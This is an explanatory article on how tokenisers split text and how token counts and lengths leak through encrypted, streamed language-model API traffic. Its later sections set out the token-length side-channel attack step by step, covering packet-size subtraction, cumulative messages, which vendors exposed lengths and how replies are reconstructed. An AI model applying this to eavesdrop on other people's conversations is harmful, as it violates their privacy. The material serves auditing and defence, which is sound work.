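# What token counts and boundaries reveal to outside observers of language model APIs

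## How tokenisers cut text into pieces of different lengths

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding it. These pieces are called *tokens*. A token can be anywhere from one byte to several words long, and the model handles it as a single unit. A separate program, the *tokeniser*, cuts incoming text into tokens and joins the model's output tokens back into readable text. It can only use tokens from a fixed list, the *vocabulary*, which developers settle before they train the model.

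Most people use the strongest models over the internet, through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets other programs send text to a service and get replies). Encryption hides the words of these exchanges from anyone watching the traffic, but not necessarily the number of tokens in a reply or the length of each one. Many services stream their replies, sending each piece as the model writes it, and most charge by the token and so report token counts to the customer. Security researchers call an unintended signal of this kind, such as the size or timing of a message, a side channel. What an outsider can infer from it depends on how tokenisers determine the length of each token.

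Language models process text as numbers. *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which publishes software for running open models, gives the example "Hello world". The tokeniser of a small model called SmolLM3 turns this text into the integers 9906 and 1917, which stand for "Hello" and " world", including the space. The text therefore has two tokens, five and six characters long, with one boundary between "Hello" and the space.

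A tokeniser could give every letter its own number, or every word. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off. Using letters requires only a tiny vocabulary, but it produces very long sequences, and a single "c" carries less meaning than "car". Using whole words shortens the sequences, but the vocabulary becomes enormous and still leaves some words out. Nearly all current models use something in between, keeping common words whole and splitting rarer ones into parts.

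Most tokenisers now use a method developed to handle words missing from a translation model's vocabulary. These vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words, while German speakers keep coining compounds. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) examined 100 rare words from their German training data, found 56 compounds and 21 names, and judged that a model could in principle translate most of the 100 from smaller parts. To find the parts, they adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a 1994 data compression algorithm that repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text.

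### Building a small vocabulary by hand

Sennrich and colleagues give a short program that runs the method on a corpus small enough to work through on paper: *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times.

The program starts from single characters and adds a mark, shown here as a raised dot, at the end of every word so that joining the pieces later restores the original words. Then it counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs, weighting each word by its frequency. For example, the pair "w e" occurs in *lower*, which appears twice, and in *newest*, which appears six times, so its count is 8. Here are the counts for all the pairs.

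| Count | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 9 | e s, s t, t · |
| 8 | w e |
| 7 | l o, o w |
| 6 | n e, e w |
| 5 | w · |
| 3 | w i, i d, d e |
| 2 | e r, r · |

Three pairs tie at 9 occurrences, so the program takes the one it found first, "e s", and merges it into a single symbol, "es". This changes other counts too. For example, "w e" drops from 8 to 2 because the "e" after the "w" in *newest* is now part of "es". The program then recounts the pairs and merges again. These are the first five merges, with the state of each word after every step.

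| Merge | Count | low ×5 | lower ×2 | newest ×6 | widest ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w e s t · | w i d e s t · |
| e + s | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w es t · | w i d es t · |
| es + t | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est · | w i d est · |
| est + · | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
| l + o | 7 | lo w · | lo w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
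| lo + w | 7 | low · | low e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |

The vocabulary began with eleven symbols (ten letters and the mark) and now has sixteen. Each merge removes one symbol from the corpus for every occurrence of the pair, so the corpus has shrunk from 95 symbols to 54. Both "low" and the ending "est" have become single tokens, although the program contains no rule about adjectives or superlatives.

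Now take *lowest*, a word that doesn't occur in the corpus. The encoder splits it into characters and replays the merges in the order in which training produced them:

l o w e s t · → l o w es t · → l o w est · → l o w est· → lo w est· → low est·

The result is two tokens, "low" and "est", with lengths 3 and 3, not counting the end mark. *Newest*, which appears six times in the corpus, is still split into n, e, w, est (lengths 1, 1, 1, 3) because there have been only five merges. The printed program runs for ten merges, and the last five produce "ne", "new", "newest", "low" with its end mark, and "wi". After that, *newest* is one token of length 6, while *lowest* stays at 3 and 3. The two words have the same number of letters and the same ending, and their token lengths differ only because one was in the training text.

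The method's only setting is the number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 in one of their systems, and the vocabularies of current models have from roughly 70,000 to over 260,000 entries. Each merge adds one entry, for whichever pair shortens the corpus most. Common words and endings get their own entries this way. A surname that appears a few times in a billion words doesn't, nor does a typing error, so the tokeniser builds them from smaller fragments in the vocabulary. In the toy vocabulary, the misspelling *lwoest* becomes l, w, o, est, and *rod* is split into single letters.

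Roberts and colleagues ran the 10,000 most frequent English words through several tokenisers and plotted words per token against frequency rank. A popular rule of thumb is 0.75 words per token. For the tokenisers of Claude (Anthropic's models) and Gemini (Google's), the average was well above 0.75 over the 5,000 most common words and approached it only near the 10,000th. For DeepSeek and Mistral, it was closer to 0.6 over the whole list. For words drawn at random from WordNet, a large English lexical database, the average fell to between 0.35 and 0.45, or two to three tokens per word.

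Tokenisers cut random strings into shorter pieces than English words. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) paired words from an English list of 236,736 entries with random strings of the same lengths, made of the letters a to z, to test how well models count letters. The English words averaged 3.17 characters per token and the random strings 1.89. Because the lengths matched, the gap comes from what the tokeniser's vocabulary contains. The gap between random strings and ordinary prose is probably larger, because a list that long consists largely of words few people use. A run of one- and two-character tokens in an otherwise plain English reply therefore suggests a name, a code, a misspelling or a stretch of another language, even to someone who cannot read the text.

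Token boundaries do not reliably follow the grammar of words. "Est" happens to be a real suffix, but the algorithm produced it only by counting. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared the cuts that public tokenisers make inside Hindi and Marathi words with a reference set that marks the meaningful parts of each word. No tokeniser placed more than 35% of its cuts between meaningful parts. Tokenisers may well do better on English, because the training texts contain so much of it.

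A tokeniser's vocabulary also reflects quirks of the text it was trained on. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, point out that the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, includes the 32-letter string "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" as a single entry, presumably from a website's menu. The same tokeniser splits the everyday Arabic word for "why" into single letters.

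### From the toy corpus to a working tokeniser

A production tokeniser differs from the toy in several ways that affect where the boundaries fall.

The merges have an order, which matters whenever two possible merges overlap. With the ten-merge vocabulary, for example, both "n e" (the sixth merge) and "e s" (the first) could apply to the word *nest*, but they share the same "e", so only one can. The encoder gives priority to the earlier merge, so "es" forms, grows into "est", and the word becomes n + est, with lengths 1 and 3. An encoder that worked from left to right and took the longest entry at each step would produce ne + s + t from the same vocabulary, with lengths 2, 1 and 1. Computing the boundaries in a text therefore requires the merge order as well as the list of tokens.

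The 2016 version of BPE starts from characters, so it has no symbol for a character that never occurred in its training text. Byte-level BPE instead starts from the 256 possible values of a byte. Since computers store all text as bytes, it can encode any input. Models without a byte-level vocabulary lose information. Petrov and colleagues found that Flan-T5, a Google model, mapped more than a tenth of the input characters to a catch-all "unknown" symbol in 42% of the 200 languages they tested.

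A tokeniser that works on bytes can split one character into several tokens. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text on the internet, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic or Hebrew letter, and three for a Chinese, Japanese or Korean character. If training never merged a character's bytes, the tokeniser leaves them in pieces. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokeniser uses three tokens for each of more than 65% of kanji, the Chinese-derived characters of Japanese. One word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, consists of a consonant with three small signs attached, and it takes nine tokens. In such cases, token length needs a stated unit, because a token may be one byte long and contain no complete character.

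Real tokenisers also split the text before they merge anything. In Hugging Face's description, a normaliser first tidies the text (it may turn capitals into small letters, for instance), a pre-tokeniser splits it into chunks that are mostly words, and BPE or another algorithm then works inside each chunk. Sennrich and colleagues had already barred merges across word boundaries for speed, since this lets the program store each distinct word once with its frequency, as in the toy corpus. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026), a blog post about finding the best possible vocabulary, uses the same shortcut to keep its calculations manageable.

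Tokens seldom run from one word into the next, so nearly every word begins at a token boundary. In a language that puts spaces between words, an outside observer can therefore use the token count as a rough upper limit on the number of words. Some tokenisers allow tokens that span several words, and the limit doesn't hold for those.

The toy corpus marks where a word ends, but the tokenisers of most current chat models attach the space to the front of the following word, as with " world" above. Pickled ML gives two entries from the GPT-5 tokeniser, " the" and " token", each with its space. If a tokeniser of this kind has " low" and "est" in its vocabulary, then *lowest* in the middle of a sentence has lengths 4 and 3 rather than 3 and 3. There is no space at the very start of a reply, and "low" and " low" are separate vocabulary entries with different numbers. Anyone who reads token lengths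 has to subtract one character from the first token of nearly every word to count its letters. If the normaliser leaves the text unchanged, the token lengths add up to the length of the whole text, including spaces and punctuation.

Finally, the software around the tokeniser adds tokens that no one typed. Hugging Face lists markers for the beginning and end of a sequence, and conversational models also get markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A service's count for a short message can therefore be noticeably higher than the count for the visible text alone.

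### WordPiece and Unigram

BPE has two well-known rivals, and they differ from it in the rule for choosing pieces.

WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs, but it chooses them by likelihood rather than raw frequency. In the usual formulation the score of a pair is

$$\text{score}(a,b) = \frac{n(ab)}{n(a)\,n(b)}$$

where $n$ is the number of times something occurs in the corpus. The toy corpus shows how much this changes. With the same starting symbols, "e s" occurs 9 times, but "e" occurs 17 times and "s" 9 times, so its score is 9 / (17 × 9), or about 0.06. The pair "i d" occurs only 3 times, but neither letter ever occurs without the other, so it scores 3 / (3 × 3), or about 0.33, the highest of all. BPE begins with "es" and WordPiece with "id", inside a word that the corpus contains only three times. The score favours letters that rarely occur apart, even if they are not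 common.

WordPiece also encodes text differently. It goes through each word from left to right and takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits at each point, rather than replaying merges. This procedure turned *nest* into ne + s + t. Google's BERT is the best-known model that uses WordPiece. BERT and its relatives mostly classify or search text rather than write replies, so WordPiece matters less for streamed output than for services that only process input text.

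Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with far too many candidate pieces and cutting the list down. According to Orchestra Research's guide *huggingface-tokenizers*, it repeatedly drops the tokens whose removal does the least damage until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. Each remaining piece has a probability. To encode a word, the tokeniser multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible split and keeps the split with the highest product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "n" has a probability of 1 in 50, "est" 1 in 20, "ne" 1 in 25, and "s" and "t" 1 in 30 each. For "nest", n + est comes to 1 in 1,000 and ne + s + t to 1 in 22,500, so the tokeniser chooses n + est. Each extra piece multiplies the total by another small fraction, so Unigram usually produces few, long tokens. Hugging Face gives T5, another Google model, as an example of a model that uses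 Unigram.

SentencePiece, often mentioned alongside these two, is a Google software library rather than a third rule, and it can train either BPE or Unigram vocabularies. Its distinctive feature is that it treats the space as an ordinary character with a visible stand-in, so it doesn't need text already split into words. That helps with languages such as Japanese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words.

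The choice of rule perhaps has little effect on the total token count an outsider sees, but it can change individual boundaries. Pickled ML found that existing methods for building vocabularies often come within about 1% of the smallest possible number of tokens on the training data. The same post gives the example of "Queue", which can be cut as Q + ue + ue or as Qu + e + ue. Both cuts have three tokens, but their lengths are 1, 2, 2 and 2, 1, 2. An observer would need the lengths to tell the cuts apart, and would need to know the right tokeniser to make sense of them.

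### The same text, different counts

Even in English, tokenisers cut the same text differently. Roberts and colleagues give the example of *antidisestablishmentarianism* (28 letters), which takes four tokens with the tokeniser of the model Fuyu, six with that of GPT-5 and nine with that of Meta's first Llama models. The average token therefore has seven letters with Fuyu and about three with the first Llama models. A plain sentence about a fox and a hedgehog takes 15 tokens with Llama 3 and 18 with Llama 1 and 2.

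One study compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text, including essays, Python code, the digits of pi and lists of emoji, with 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters for each kind. The number of characters per token differed between tokenisers by roughly 20 to 50% for most kinds of text and by 100% for numbers and emoji. For most models, the kind of text made an even bigger difference, with nearly ten times as many characters per token in code and essays as in emoji. Essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers. A token count is therefore a loose measure of how much someone wrote unless the observer knows roughly what kind of text it was.

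Differences between languages are even larger. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues counted the tokens in each version of about 2,000 sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. With the tokeniser that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time, Portuguese came closest to English, with about 1.5 times as many tokens. Bulgarian took 2.6 times as many as English, Arabic 3 times and Shan 15 times.

Tokenisers have changed since then. Arimbur and colleagues repeated the exercise in November 2026 with nine public tokenisers and 25 combinations of Indian languages and scripts, using sentences from the same collection. The table shows some of their token counts as multiples of the English count under the same tokeniser.

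| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Hindi | Marathi | Odia | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100,277 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 12.48 | 12.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 2.81 | 3.00 | 5.58 | 6.44 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131,072 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 12.93 | 12.45 |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 1.57 | 1.82 | 5.01 | 13.72 |
| Sarvam-30B | 262,144 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 1.81 |

The Hindi multiple fell by two thirds from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, while the multiple for Santali (in its own script, Ol Chiki) rose slightly. A larger vocabulary explains part of the improvement, but the vocabulary's contents matter more. Mistral-Nemo and DeepSeek-V3 have vocabularies of almost the same size, yet Odia's multiple is more than twice as high on Mistral-Nemo. Sarvam, an Indian company, trained its tokeniser for these languages, and its multiples for all 25 are at or below 2.5.

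The link between these multiples and token length is clearest with GPT-4's tokeniser, which averages about one character per token on the Devanagari script of Hindi and Marathi because BPE has hardly any merges to apply. With such a tokeniser, average token length alone would distinguish Hindi from English, though it should do so much less sharply with GPT-4o's.

Token counts depend on script as well as language. Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters, and Arimbur and colleagues compared Latin and native-script versions of about 10,000 Wikipedia strings in each of 12 South Asian languages. With GPT-4's tokeniser, the Latin version took between a quarter and about half as many tokens as the native script. With GPT-4o's, the two counts were close for most languages. With Sarvam-30B's, the Latin version took 9 to 37% more tokens for ten of the eleven Indian languages.

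*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured 24 tokenisers on 15 languages and reports that GPT-2 produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, compared with less than 4 times for newer tokenisers such as Qwen2.5. Petrov and colleagues compared whole translated sentences and found that GPT-2 produces 3.0 times as many tokens in Japanese as in English. Per-word ratios are unreliable for a language written without spaces, because they depend on what one counts as a word. The sentence-based ratio is the better guide to how long a Japanese reply will look to an outside observer.

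A provider can also change the tokeniser from one model version to the next, or keep it for years. OpenAI's GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues compared DeepSeek's current V4 models with DeepSeek-V3 and found that they encode plain text identically and that only the added special tokens differ. Sarvam-M gives exactly the same counts as Mistral-Nemo, the model it derives from. These comparisons are possible because the tokenisers are public. Anthropic and Google do not publish tokenisers for Claude and Gemini, so outsiders must infer what they can about those vocabularies from token counts and boundaries.

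The best-documented recent change came with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic announced an updated tokeniser and warned that the same input could map to roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, sent the Opus 4.7 system prompt (the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model) to Anthropic's token-counting service. The prompt took 7,335 tokens with Opus 4.7, 1.46 times the 5,039 it took with Opus 4.6, so the average token in it was almost a third shorter. A 30-page PDF, mostly text, took only 1.08 times as many tokens.

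Other measurements fall mostly between these. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that the developer Abhishek Ray found an average ratio of 1.325 for real material from Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) and 1.47 for technical documentation. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, used over one million requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter makes a rough estimate of one token for every four ordinary characters. Relative to that estimate, Anthropic's counts rose by 32 to 45% after the change, with the largest increases for short prompts. The sample covers the same users before and after the change but not the same texts, so some of the increase may come from differences in what people sent. Willison's comparison used identical text but only one document of its kind.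 Together, these measurements suggest that Anthropic's upper figure is about right as an average for English prose and code but too low as a maximum.

The change also affected languages unevenly. A post on a personal blog, *opus 4.7* (2026), tested 53 languages and 12 types of data. Counts did not change for Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, digits or JSON (a common data format). English prose grew by 31%, source code by 22%, and identifiers in the style of "getUserByEmail" by 51%. The post's explanation is that Anthropic dropped long English merges from the vocabulary. This fits the pattern, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. Hindi's multiple relative to English must therefore have fallen by about a quarter, even though the tokeniser cuts Hindi as it did before.

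According to Anthropic's *Token counting* documentation, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos from version 5 to 5.2 all use the new tokeniser, and their token counts are roughly 30% higher than those of models before Opus 4.7. Anthropic advises customers who plan to switch to count the same request under both models.

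## Listing what each outside observer can measure

Token lengths and counts reveal information only to someone who can measure them, so an assessment of a service starts by listing possible observers. Most are one of four types. A *network observer* watches encrypted packets pass between a customer and the service. A *paying customer* sends requests and reads the replies. A *gateway* or reseller forwards requests from many customers to one or more providers. *Another tenant* is a customer whose requests run on the same hardware as someone else's.

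| Observer | Length of each token | Total tokens in a reply | Timing | Counts the service reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network observer | Yes, if each token travels in its own unpadded message; otherwise sums or nothing | Exact if each token has its own message, otherwise an estimate from total size | Arrival time of every packet | No, encryption hides them |
| Paying customer | For the visible text of their own replies, if the service sends one token at a time or the tokeniser is public | Yes, from the reported count | Yes, for their own requests | Yes, for their own requests |
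| Gateway or reseller | The same as the customer, for every customer it serves | Yes | Yes, for all the traffic it forwards | Yes, and it could change them |
| Another tenant | Normally no | Normally no | Delays in their own requests that depend on other people's | No |

Services deliberately give customers and gateways most of these figures, while network observers and other tenants depend on side channels. The term comes from attacks on encryption hardware, in which researchers recovered secret keys from a chip's power consumption or timing. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), Hintz extended the idea to networks in 2002 by using traffic patterns to identify which encrypted websites people visited. The paper treats such leaks as a by-product of building systems for efficiency, not as a flaw in the encryption.

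### What each position involves

A network observer needs access to some point between the customer and the service. Microsoft's examples are a state agency operating at the internet provider level, someone on the same local network, and someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this observer sees only the time, size and direction of each packet, and can tell where one exchange ends and the next begins. Separating exchanges is probably harder on a busy connection than in the paper's experiments.

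Packet sizes are easy to collect, but drawing conclusions from them takes more work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding AI agents that employees run without permission, lists the drawbacks for a company that wants to monitor its staff this way. The company needs a capture point on the network path and trained models for every agent and provider. The result is a probability, and it doesn't identify the program or person responsible.

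Customers can read their own replies despite encryption, but they are still outsiders to whatever the provider withholds, such as hidden instructions. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), a paper on auditing token bills, describes customers as seeing the returned text and the reported usage, but not the inside of the service. In a streamed reply, the usage figures come last. A developer guide, *Responses API streaming*, notes that the true count appears only in the event that closes an OpenAI response, and Microsoft warns customers of its own version of the service that they may never receive the count if the stream breaks off. Customers can also see where tokens begin and end in a stream if the service sends them one at a time.

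A gateway decrypts each request and encrypts it again for the provider, so it can read the full text, which matters more than the measurements in the table. The gateway matters here mainly because it splits the path into two encrypted connections, and a network observer can watch either. It also makes token counts harder to interpret. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the prompt token counts that services report through OpenRouter with a local count, and treats a persistent surplus as a sign of added instructions. The surplus alone doesn't show which company on the path added them.

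Another tenant can measure other people's activity only through its effect on the tenant's own requests. A server can keep the intermediate results from processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so the reply begins sooner. The tenant can send a guess at someone's prompt and time the reply. *Mirage* (2026) proposes a defence that covers the delay before the first token, the gaps between later tokens, and the order in which replies to simultaneous requests arrive. These signals show whether someone recently sent similar text, but not the length of each token in that person's reply.

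Some services offer confidential serving, which uses special hardware to shield a customer's data even from the machine's operator. *OTRO* (2026) addresses an attack on such systems in which an observer reconstructs the prompt from the tokeniser's activity, presumably from the memory locations it reads while looking up tokens. Watching memory this closely requires much deeper access to the machine than an ordinary tenant has.

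One person can be both a customer and a network observer, and the published attacks generally assume this. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) allows its network observer to sign up as a customer and collect sample replies. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a curious colleague who uses the same application as the victim and monitors a shared network. A service that sells accounts to the public should therefore assume that any network observer also knows the exact format of its messages before encryption.

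### From token to packet

Cloudflare hosts models and also runs a gateway. Its 2024 post, *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, has enough detail to follow one reply from the model to the user. The reply came from a small Llama 2 model prompted to say something about Portugal.

The model's first token is "Port". The server puts it into an *event*, a short message that a web server can send over a connection it keeps open. OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events* describes the same mechanism for OpenAI's models. The content of the event is in JSON, which gives each value a label. Without the padding that Cloudflare has since added, an event in its format reads

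`data: {"response":"Port"}`

Encryption software then turns the event into a *record* using TLS, the standard that secures most web traffic. The network carries the record in one or more packets. The user's browser or program decrypts the record, extracts the word and displays it, while the server sends the next token, "ug", in a separate event.

Encryption does little to disguise the size because of how modern TLS ciphers work. They use the secret key to generate a stream of random-looking bytes and combine it with the message one byte at a time, so a message of 25 bytes becomes 25 bytes of unreadable data. A fixed amount of overhead is added, including a code that lets the recipient detect tampering. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relationship as

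$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

where $C$ is a constant. Block ciphers, the other main family, work on chunks of a fixed size and round the message up, typically to a multiple of 16 bytes. The events for "Port" and "ug" take 25 and 23 bytes, so a block cipher would round both up to 32, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. Longer tokens would still spill into another block, so this would blur the lengths without removing them.

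Cloudflare's packets behave as the formula predicts. The packet with "Port" has a length of 95 and the packet with "ug" has a length of 93. Subtracting the tokens gives

95 − 4 = 91 and 93 − 2 = 91

Everything around the token therefore takes up 91 bytes in each packet. The visible part of the event, from `data:` to the closing bracket, accounts for 21 of them, and line breaks, encryption overhead and packet headers presumably make up the rest. An observer who knows this total can subtract it from the size of each later packet to get the token's length. For example, the token " southern" later in the reply, nine characters with its space, would produce a packet of 100 bytes.

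Weiss and colleagues suggest two ways to find the size of the wrapper. An observer can connect as an ordinary user and compare the packets with the text, or take the smallest packet in a stream and assume that it holds a single character. An auditor can use the first method to test whether a service exposes token lengths. It does if the packet size minus the length of a known token is always the same.

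Records are a better unit than packets for this test, because one packet can hold several records and a long record can span several packets. McDonald and Bar Or got their sizes from the record lengths, which TLS leaves unencrypted.

### What changes the reading

The simple subtraction works when every message holds one token and the rest of the message never changes in size. Many services stream differently. If the third token in the Portugal reply is "al", the three tokens with Cloudflare's 91-byte wrapper would look like this under different arrangements.

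| How the service sends the text | Packet sizes | What an observer can work out |
|---|---|---|
| One token per message | 95, 93, 93 | Lengths 4, 2, 2 |
| All the text so far in every message | 95, 97, 99 | Lengths 4, 2, 2 |
| All three tokens merged into one event | 99 | 8 characters, number of tokens unknown |

**Cumulative messages.** In 2024 ChatGPT's web page received the whole reply so far with every new token. The length of a token is then the difference between one message and the previous one:

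$$t_i = |m_i| - |m_{i-1}|$$

The wrapper cancels out, so the observer needs its size only for the first token. Long replies complicate this because their messages eventually become too large for one packet. Weiss and colleagues found that ChatGPT's packets carried at most 1,200 bytes, including a 28-byte header, which left 1,172 for the message. A message of 3,000 bytes therefore arrived as two full packets and one of 684 bytes (the remaining 656 plus a header). To recover the message's size, the observer only has to subtract the headers and add up the pieces.

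**Several tokens per packet.** When Zhang and colleagues examined DeepSeek, its chat page sent one token per packet with a 102-byte wrapper, which exposed the length of every token. Its API sent one to three tokens per packet, each with its own 264-byte wrapper. One API packet of 804 bytes must have held three tokens, because four wrappers alone would need 1,056 bytes, and two would leave an implausible 276 characters for two tokens. Three wrappers take up 792 bytes, leaving 12 characters for the tokens themselves. Three tokens can share 12 characters in 55 ways, so the observer learns the exact token count and the total length, but not the length of each token.

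If a service merges several tokens into one event, an observer can only estimate the token count. McDonald and Bar Or estimated the number of tokens per event for 28 models by assuming an average of 4.52 characters per token. They put 21 models at about one token per event, Claude 3 Haiku at 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 17.7 and the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash at about 55. OpenAI's models were among the 21, but Zhang and colleagues found two tokens in 98% of packets from the GPT API, probably because each token had its own event and two events shared a packet.

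**Compression.** The size formula applies to the data that enters the cipher. If a service compresses the stream first, the repeated wrapper shrinks to almost nothing, and a token's size depends partly on whether similar text appeared earlier in the reply. Weiss and colleagues found no compression, padding or other encoding at the vendors they studied, and they warn that compression may not close the channel. Compression can also open another channel. CRIME and BREACH, two older attacks on encrypted web traffic that Cloudflare cites as precedents, recovered secrets from how well the text around them compressed.

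**Replies sent whole.** When a service sends a finished reply in one piece, each packet is filled before the next begins, so packet sizes don't reveal anything about individual tokens. An observer can still see the total size and use it to estimate the token count. At 4.52 characters per token, a reply of 9,000 characters has roughly 2,000 tokens, but the ratio varies with the kind of text. Microsoft recommends turning off streaming to users who worry about the attack.

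The subtraction gives a number of bytes, which equals the number of characters only in plain English text. The Russian word "да" ("yes") has two letters but takes four bytes, the same as "Port". JSON also writes a line break as two characters, a backslash and an "n", and allows a service to replace any non-English letter with a six-character code, which would turn "да" into 12 bytes. When a tokeniser splits a character into several tokens, a server that sends valid text has to hold back the first of them until the rest arrive, so one message carries two or more tokens.

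Events in OpenAI's Responses API carry a sequence number, according to *Responses API streaming*, so the wrapper should grow by a byte when the number goes from 9 to 10 and again from 99 to 100. An observer can predict these changes and correct for them. Random padding is harder to correct for because the observer doesn't know how many bytes to subtract.

Timing can also vary between runs. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same query twice, the DeepSeek timings matched closely, but some GPT replies arrived in sudden bursts that did not recur.

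### Which services have exposed token lengths

Weiss and colleagues published the first survey in March 2024. They examined 16 services and found the side channel in 11 of them:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT, its marketplace of custom chatbots and its API
- Microsoft's Copilot
- Anthropic's Claude
- Cloudflare's Workers AI
- five writing and office assistants (from Writesonic, Notion, ClickUp, TextCortex and CKSource)

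The researchers marked Poe, Perplexity and Copy AI as possible cases of exposure. Only Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot showed none. They then trained a model on the token lengths and reconstructed the text of more than a quarter of the replies. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because several of these companies changed their streams in response to this or later research.

Cloudflare added random padding to Workers AI and to all streams through its gateway as soon as it learned of the attack. It says this protects gateway customers even if the provider behind the gateway has done nothing. That is true of the connection between the customer and Cloudflare, but an observer between Cloudflare and the provider would still see the stream as the provider sent it.

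In June 2025, McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers of their attack, which uses packet sizes and timing. They report fixes at OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure service in October. Other providers declined to act or never answered. McDonald and Bar Or made all their measurements, including the estimates of tokens per event, before these fixes.

In an October 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues surveyed defences again and grouped current services into seven arrangements. Of these, they judged only the chat pages that large vendors run themselves to be fully defended.

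| Arrangement | What the service did | What a network observer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Combined tokens and padded packets to several thousand bytes | Almost nothing about individual tokens |
| DeepSeek's chat page | One token per packet, no padding | Every token length |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | Number of tokens and their combined length |
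| GPT, Claude and Gemini APIs | About two tokens per packet | Combined length of each group |
| A company's own chat page built on a vendor's API | Sent the text on to its users token by token | Every token length, even if the vendor padded its part |

A chat page built on a vendor's API is the easiest case to overlook. Its developers may choose a provider partly because it pads its streams, but that padding ends at their own server. Zhang and colleagues found that common web frameworks, including Next.js, have no built-in way to pad what the server sends to the user's browser. A buyer who wants to know whether an application exposes token lengths therefore needs to measure the application's connection to the user as well as its connection to the provider's API.

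The row for the GPT API is probably out of date. Zhang and colleagues knew of no company other than Cloudflare that claimed to pad its API, but McDonald and Bar Or date OpenAI's fix to August 2025. According to OpenAI's current API reference, streaming events include a field of random characters by default to even out their sizes. Customers who trust the network between their application and OpenAI can turn the field off to save bandwidth. An auditor should check this setting, because turning the field off exposes the differences in size again.

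The 2026 papers add little about individual companies. *SkillWatermark* (2026) mentions in passing that the 2024 method is now ineffective because several providers pad or batch their tokens, but it presents no measurements. The survey by Zhang and colleagues supports this claim for the large vendors' own chat pages but contradicts it for DeepSeek's chat page and for applications that stream text onward without padding. Pouryousef and colleagues use the word "cloud" in their title, but they captured the traffic of ten open models running on their own server. Their data show what an unprotected stream reveals, but not which commercial services still send one.

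## Testing whether token lengths reveal the text of a reply

A network observer who has worked out the length of every token in a reply still has only a list of numbers, and many texts produce the same list. Weiss and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "She has a ___ and a ___", where the first gap takes a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 nouns of four letters and 905 of five, so the number of grammatical sentences is

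880 × 905 = 795,600

The example is generous to the observer, who in practice wouldn't know the other five words either.

Another example from the same paper is "I need more details about your rash." Its token lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1, counting the space before each word. "I hear your brother wants this book." has the same lengths if every word is a single token. Reconstruction relies on the fact that a chatbot answering a question is far more likely to write the first sentence.

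### How much the lengths leave open

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. Let $R$ be the reply as a sequence of tokens and $T$ the sequence of their lengths. Once the observer has seen a particular sequence of lengths $t$, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(R \mid T=t) = -\sum_r p(r \mid t)\,\log_2 p(r \mid t)$$

where $p(r \mid t)$ is the probability of reply $r$ among all replies with those lengths. If the 795,600 sentences were equally likely, it would come to 19.6 bits.

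Averaged over all possible length sequences, the quantities add up:

$$H(R) = H(T) + H(R \mid T)$$

An observer's uncertainty about a reply before seeing its token lengths equals the information the lengths give about the reply plus the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), a paper on how models represent text, uses this rule for the total length of a sequence. The rule also applies to the lengths of individual tokens, because the tokens in a sequence determine both.

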